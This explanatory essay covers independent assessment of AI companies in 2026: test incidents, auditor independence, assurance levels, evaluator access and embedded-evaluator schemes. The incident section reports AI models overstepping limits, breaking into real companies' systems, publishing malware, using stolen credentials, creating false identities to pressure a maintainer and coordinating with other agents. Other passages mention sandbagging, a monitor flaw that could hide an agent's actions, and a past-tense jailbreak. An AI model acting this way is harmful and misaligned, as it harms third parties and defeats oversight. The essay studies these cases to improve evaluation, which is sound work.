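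### When tests reached real systems

Between April and July 2026, several tests themselves caused or threatened harm outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, begun after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in or through test environments run by Irregular. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

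In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In every run, it recognised that the system was real and continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

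Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models were pursuing their assigned task under a false assumption about where they were. That seems a fair account of most of the behaviour, but not of Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic also criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly cautions that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison.

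The incidents show a basic weakness in how tests are run. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before testing began, and neither was watching the runs closely enough to notice the attacks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed them either. The false statement in the prompt made matters worse, because a model that treats everything around it as simulated has no grounds for avoiding harm to a real company. Much of the damage happened because the models mistook real systems for part of a test, which is the reverse of evaluators' usual worry that a model will recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

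AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given its models internet access, so that they would have the same resources as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in one of its 35.

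In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore no longer independent of one another, which is a problem for the statistics.

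AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admits it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live and had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Some faulty prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't say how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people, so the 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

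These accidents provide some evidence about whether test results carry over to the real world. AISI had concluded in April that a leading model could attack small, weakly defended networks. Simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords, were enough to breach the organisations in Anthropic's report, which suggests AISI's conclusion was sound. Ordinary defences also worked in several cases. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, and a careful human stopped the attack on the open-source project.

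AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, monitor tests as they happen and check that each task has a permitted solution. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. Cutting off access protects outsiders, but the test may understate what the model can do, because a real attacker could find tools and information online.

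## What makes an assessment independent?

Anthropic and AISI investigated the mistakes in their own tests in 2026 and published their findings. Both reports were candid, but readers still had to trust the organisation at fault to give a complete account. An independent assessor can reduce the need for that trust, but an assessor is not independent just because it is a separate organisation.

### Seven conditions

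Independence is easier to judge as a set of conditions that an outsider can check one at a time:

- Selection and payment: someone other than the company chooses the assessor and sets the fee. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that developers may otherwise pick the assessors most favourable to them.
- Ties: the assessor and its staff don't own shares in the company, sell it other services or move back and forth between the two.
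- Access: the assessor can see enough to check the company's claims instead of repeating them.
- Scope and method: the assessor decides what to examine and what counts as a failure. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), describe an audit of Pymetrics, a seller of hiring software, in which the company helped to frame the questions.
- Publication: the company can correct factual errors but can't suppress a finding. HireVue, which also sells hiring software, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results of its audit.
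- Protection from retaliation: an unwelcome finding doesn't cost the assessor its access or its next contract, or bring a lawsuit.
- Accountability: somebody checks the assessor's own work and can punish carelessness or dishonesty.

An assessor can meet one condition and fail another. DeepSeek took no part in METR's evaluation of DeepSeek-R1, so the company could not shape the method or withhold the findings, but METR could not see the company's internal records. METR's team had access to GPT-4 before its release but tested it under a non-disclosure agreement.

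Some remedies improve one condition at the expense of another. If a public body appoints private auditors, the company can no longer choose one it expects to be lenient. However, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out that appointing auditors this way may cause delays, and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would. They could still have a conflict of interest if they sold the company other services.

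A company that controls the scope of its own assessment can get a favourable report even if everyone involved is honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls one version of this "portfolio blindness", where auditors approve a company's best-known product and never look at a riskier internal model. An accurate report on the product then gives a misleading picture of the company.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

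The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms and could examine confidential records of the kind that AI evaluators rarely see. But Enron also paid Andersen for consulting. *Outsider Oversight* cites the combined audit and consulting fees, along with Andersen's fear of losing a very lucrative client, as a classic example of compromised independence.

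The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created an oversight board for the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former heads of the financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

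The same conflict could arise in technology. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms and sets criteria for the auditor's independence. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether a firm such as PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation systems if it also audited that company's finances.

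Many things went wrong at Enron, so that single case can't show how much of the failure came from the way Andersen earned its fees. To find that out, someone would have to change how auditors are chosen and paid for some companies and compare them with the rest.

### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and her colleagues ran a trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. The factories in the trial hired and paid private firms to carry out the audits. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 factories. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

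These rules did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them, and Duflo and colleagues changed four things at the other 233, which they chose at random:

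- Assignment: the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy bonus: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

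Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare both sets of audits with independent measurements.

Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% of factories were at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found that 59% of the factories exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points (95% interval roughly 16 to 31), or about 80%.

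Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at factories that had hired it themselves, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. They risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The fall in pollution is less certain than the result on false reports. The interval is about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

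The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator also adopted predetermined fees.

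### How far the comparison carries

The trial is strong evidence that certificates and written rules don't keep auditors honest if their income depends on pleasing the client. That incentive isn't specific to pollution audits. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that paying auditors the same fee whatever they find is not enough, because they may still expect future work to depend on the result.

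The Gujarat pollution reforms would be harder to copy in AI. A back-check works because a chimney emits a definite amount of smoke, which a second team can measure with the same equipment. But two honest evaluators can get very different scores for the same AI model. ARC Prize got very different scores for GPT-6 Astra when it used two harnesses. Repeating a test with the same model version, harness and budget would expose invented results, but it would not reveal that the original test was too weak. Random assignment would still help, because a company could no longer choose the evaluator whose honest methods happened to be the most lenient.

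AI evaluators also depend on companies for access, which often matters more to them than fees. With a central fund, an evaluator would no longer need the company's money, but the company could still refuse to share an unreleased model. A closer equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

Auditors may also need months to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when the auditor has to invest in understanding the client. Finally, the factories faced a regulator that could shut them down. A developer that has volunteered for an assessment can ignore the findings, so an honest report might change nothing.

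### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 others, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each higher level requires auditors to see more and take less on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months with one system, remote access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
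| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, partial access to models' internals, training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to models and training data, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
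| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several teams, inspections at short notice, hardware checks, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ in the statements they can support. After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, it could say that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where one party assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

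*Frontier AI Auditing* places the best practice as of December 2025 at AAL-1 and lists METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. Most other assessments fell short because evaluators usually had only an ordinary user's access. The paper projected that AAL-2 would become possible by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though the paper describes both dates as uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

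The independence rules also get stricter with each level. AAL-1 auditors mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and requires auditors to have several sources of income. The requirement that someone other than the audited company pay starts only at AAL-3. The Gujarat trial is a reason to apply that requirement at lower levels, because the auditors there misreported simple readings that needed no deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

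Labeling each audit with a level would make it harder for an AI company to present three weeks of testing as proof that the whole company is safe. Financial audits are often misunderstood in a similar way: the public believes they guarantee the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. But the label helps only if readers know what it means, and a company could still advertise that it had "passed an audit" without stating the level.

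### AVERI and its funders

Brundage founded the institute behind the paper, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), after seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser. AVERI launched in January 2026 as a nonprofit that develops auditing standards and argues for their adoption. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI doesn't intend to build a business selling audits, though Brundage mentions in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans pilot projects with companies.

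Its funders include the philanthropic organisations Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that specialises in AI. Current and former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives, have also donated. No donor provides more than half of the funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models.

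Judged by the seven conditions, AVERI does well on payment because it doesn't depend on audit fees. Its record on ties is more mixed. The insurer writes standards for AI and would benefit if companies needed audits to show that they met them, but it also has a reason to want accurate audits, because it loses money when it underestimates a risk. The employees who donated may want more scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage told Kahn, but their donations still connect AVERI to the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and who could benefit from rising demand for audits. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and readers can weigh them because AVERI and the paper disclose them.

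### Researchers whom nobody invited

This kind of audit needs the company's cooperation. *Outsider Oversight* puts more weight on third parties that the company did not choose, including academics, journalists and campaign groups. They can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, and they have no contract to lose. In 2026, one person reported that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were unsolvable, months before OpenAI's audit reached a similar conclusion.

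Uninvited researchers do well on selection, scope and publication, but badly on access and protection. They usually can't test a model before its release or with its safeguards switched off, and they can't see how a company uses models internally. Their work can also look like an attack. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which may break the company's terms of use. The company can then close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

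*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits by the company. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Researchers need the technical protection too because losing an account can end a project even without a lawsuit.

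A later paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at each company, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer concerned. The shared system is needed because the same trick often works on several companies' models. If a researcher discovers that putting a request in the past tense gets around one model's refusals, and tells only that model's developer, other models may remain exposed.

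The main objection to safe harbours is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Companies also can't always tell a careful test from a real attempt at misuse while it is happening. Disclosure rules help because a genuine researcher will report a flaw and a criminal normally won't, but the company learns this only afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* also supports safe harbours for researchers who follow established practice and remain liable for harm they cause through misconduct. It disagrees with advocates of outsider oversight mostly about priorities. Invited auditors are better placed than outsiders to check claims about secret systems, but less well placed to notice what they and the company have both ignored.

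### Expertise and distance

Anyone competent to assess a leading AI company has probably worked for one, collaborated with one or studied alongside its staff. Few people have both the technical and the policy knowledge needed, and the companies often hire them away with large salaries. A rule against all past ties would exclude many of the best assessors, including Brundage.

The longer an auditor works with a company, the better it understands that company and the more it may want to keep the relationship. Some psychologists who study auditing have argued that people can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat trial is somewhat encouraging because the same firms became much more honest when their incentives changed. But random assignment also separated auditors from the clients who had chosen them, so the trial did not test whether an auditor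 can be honest about a long-standing client.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting experts with ties to a company help audit it, while limiting their influence. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. A recent employee could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction. The paper also suggests mixed teams of people from accounting firms, security companies, nonprofits and universities, who would make up for one another's gaps.

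Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are harder to adopt from other fields. Those rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. The paper names seven leading companies with safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A firm that audited all seven for equal fees and had no other income would earn 14.3% of its fees from each, which is just under the 15% limit but well over the 10% limit. It could lower this share by also auditing smaller AI companies, but it would then need more staff from the same small pool.

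Share ownership causes similar problems. A former employee of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, and almost anyone with a pension may own a little of Google or Microsoft through an index fund. A sensible rule would treat these cases differently, because a few dollars' worth of Google in a pension is unlikely to change an auditor's judgement, while a large holding in one private company might. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests, which would let readers see the size of each tie.

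## What access do outside evaluators get, and on whose terms?

Most outside evaluators have the same access as any paying customer. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that they usually reach a model only through its public API, which lets programs send it prompts and receive replies. Developers rarely let them see training data, code or training records. An evaluator with more access can check more kinds of claims, but the developer decides how much access to grant, for how long, and what the evaluator may publish.

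### What each grade of access can establish

An evaluator who uses the public interface can find out what an ordinary user could get from a model. This is a fair way to test safeguards, because most attackers use the same interface, but a poor way to measure the model's underlying ability. Several independent organisations had this problem with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would have revealed little about Fable 5 itself.

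Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. An evaluator with black-box access sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. A model that passes every test the evaluator thinks of may still fail on other prompts. An evaluator who can also work with the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, can calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer. They can also read the model's activations, or train it further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

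AISI's sandbagging exercise supports part of this argument. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance, and nobody can do that through an interface that only returns replies. But the testers could also read activations and still misclassified most of the models, which suggests that the benefit of deeper access is limited by the available methods.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. With the training data, an auditor could search directly for leaked test questions, whereas OpenAI had to prompt models about SWE-bench to find out what they had memorised. Developers have good reason to guard this material and the weights. But Casper and colleagues argue that auditors don't need copies, because they can run their methods on the developer's servers or in a secure room,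 under contracts that penalise leaks.

A developer can also provide a version of the model without safeguards, which can reveal abilities that the safeguards hide. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off. It also tested a "railfree" version, which lacked even the refusals learned in training. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that sell DNA. The railfree version found a way past one commercial tool in the large majority of attempts, though SecureBio considers the method inconvenient in practice. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused the task.

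An evaluator with only the launch version would have learned that Sol refused the task, but not that it could do it. This difference matters as soon as somebody finds a way around the refusals. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards on a separate set of prompts, and the model refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models.

Evaluators may also ask for a model's raw chain of thought, since companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can show whether an agent failed at a task or decided not to do it, though it is becoming less informative in some models, including GPT-6 Astra. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies supplied their most capable internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company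 instead of a single product and did not tie the work to a launch date. This approach lets METR examine models that a company uses internally but has not released. In return, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

Evaluators need access to a company's staff and internal documents to check how it behaves. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. Even a perfect test of the model might have missed these flaws, because they were in the monitoring system.

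### The AEF-1 standard

AI companies have for years given some outside testers more access than the public gets. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says outside assessors can confirm safety claims and add expertise and independent methods. But it recommends such assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer.

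The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, responded with AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an assessment. SecureBio helped to write it and has published how it applies each part:

- Access: SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one that customers will get, with the same tools and settings. It also requests a version without safeguards. If its access was too limited for a sound judgement, it says so in its public report.
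- Conflicts of interest: SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding.
- Autonomy: SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own report. The developer sees a draft and can point out confidential business information.
- Transparency: the report lists the tests, settings, results and model versions, and the dates when SecureBio had access.
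- Redaction: SecureBio may remove dangerous biological details or protected trade secrets, but a developer can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable. SecureBio indicates whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some ways. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest, to check for contamination. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't use the results to train for particular questions.

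AEF-1 has already revealed a serious shortage of time for outside evaluators. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, though according to the standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and then got only four, according to a disclosure reported by NPR. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release and that the problem will probably get worse.

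The lack of time mainly weakens any reassuring results, since a dangerous task that the model completed counts however short the test was.

Developers would be reluctant to leave a finished model unused for a month while competitors release theirs, but they can avoid much of the delay by sharing an earlier version first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had given outside assessors both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. An evaluator could prepare and run most tests on an early version, then spend a few days checking whether the results had changed in the final one. Without that preparation, four days is very little time to evaluate a new model.

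AEF-1 let readers know about the shortage but could not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator can refuse a bad offer, but the developer may then launch the model without that evaluator's assessment.

### METR's disclosed ties

METR has been unusually open about its incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", which let it work on unreleased models and use their products for free. Apart from this free use, it takes no payment from the companies or their employees, and it chooses its own research methods.

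Some of METR's ties to AI companies are personal. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people directly involved in the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company staff. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

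These ties are a reason to look for bias in METR's work, but they don't prove that any finding is biased. METR's funding problem is also shrinking. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It could now pay for much more computing time, though it still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models.

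### The embedded schemes

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. METR and Redwood had already tested a small version of the idea at OpenAI. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

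Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four, so the table compares its arrangement with the summer pilot and with Anthropic's scheme.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Model testing, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
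| Staff and length | One researcher from each, for three weeks | A plan to build capacity over five years | Six people for four months |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Direct contact with employees | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Reporting standards not yet settled | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
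| Publication | A broad public summary; OpenAI got the full 61 pages | Evaluators can report incidents; details not yet settled | Two public reports |

#### Anthropic and Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the embedded evaluation work at Anthropic. Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's" in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators will be able to watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

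Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company thinks pooled or government money would be better. It says it chose the present arrangement because the work is urgent. METR and other nonprofits are discussing a different approach with Anthropic, in which they would use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

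Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to bring Claude into large companies, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damaging report could therefore make Accenture's clients less willing to buy a service it has spent heavily to provide. NPR found that the companies did not address this possible conflict in their press releases about the evaluation.

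On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition. The researchers also opposed payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, but nothing in the announcement suggests such an arrangement.

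There is still a practical argument for using Accenture. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a handful of small nonprofits could not provide permanent teams for every leading developer. Accenture can hire quickly, and its size makes it less dependent on any one customer. Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the final say over the evaluators' reports to someone with no stake in sales of Claude.

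#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each organisation a different subject. Apollo will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims require different evidence. To check the claim about training, for example, Apollo needs training data, records of rewards and intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI has agreed to provide all of these for selected models.

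METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model tries many tasks and earns rewards for success. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for another assessment of its monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro.

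Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but if it later evaluates a model whose training it helped to debug, it will partly be assessing its own work.

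Payment arrangements also differ. METR's policy is not to take money from AI companies, and it says it was not paid for its earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

#### What Apollo can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot, where METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. But the removed information can include evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may still have to accept some of Apollo's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

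The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo could report the gap if it found it in the monitor's records. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not publish the account.

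The attestation rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an official report could do unfair damage. However, an employee's most useful information may not be in any record, and the rule makes it hard for Apollo to publish such information without the company's help.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access is also limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, since a document can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive.

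### Is this "employee-level" access?

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall far short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

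Von Arx is mainly concerned about interviews with employees, because they help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who doesn't know a problem exists won't ask for the relevant documents. If OpenAI chooses the interviewees, it can limit what the evaluator thinks to ask, even without meaning to hide anything. Apollo can suggest other employees, but only those it already knows about.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

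OpenAI is right that there are no standards, as Anthropic also acknowledges. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the programme differs from what Altman promised. Employees don't normally need permission to talk to colleagues about work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and sees value in their investigations, but he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He hopes it will lead to fuller access. OpenAI instead presents the programme as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord.

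A stronger argument for OpenAI's restrictions is that evaluators could carry secrets to its competitors. METR, for instance, also works with Anthropic. The summer pilot addressed this risk by having someone accompany the researchers on site and giving them OpenAI devices that never left the building. These precautions protect secrets without giving managers a say in every conversation, so the risk of leaks is a better reason to limit what evaluators take out of the building than to limit whom they meet.

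It is too early to conclude that Anthropic's scheme gives evaluators more than Apollo's terms do. Anthropic's promise of employee-like access is broader, but Apollo's terms are much more specific, and outsiders can criticise a specific limit more easily than a general promise. The important test will be what Accenture can publish when it finds something Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

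In October 2026, about a month before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

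Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedded assessors. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon.

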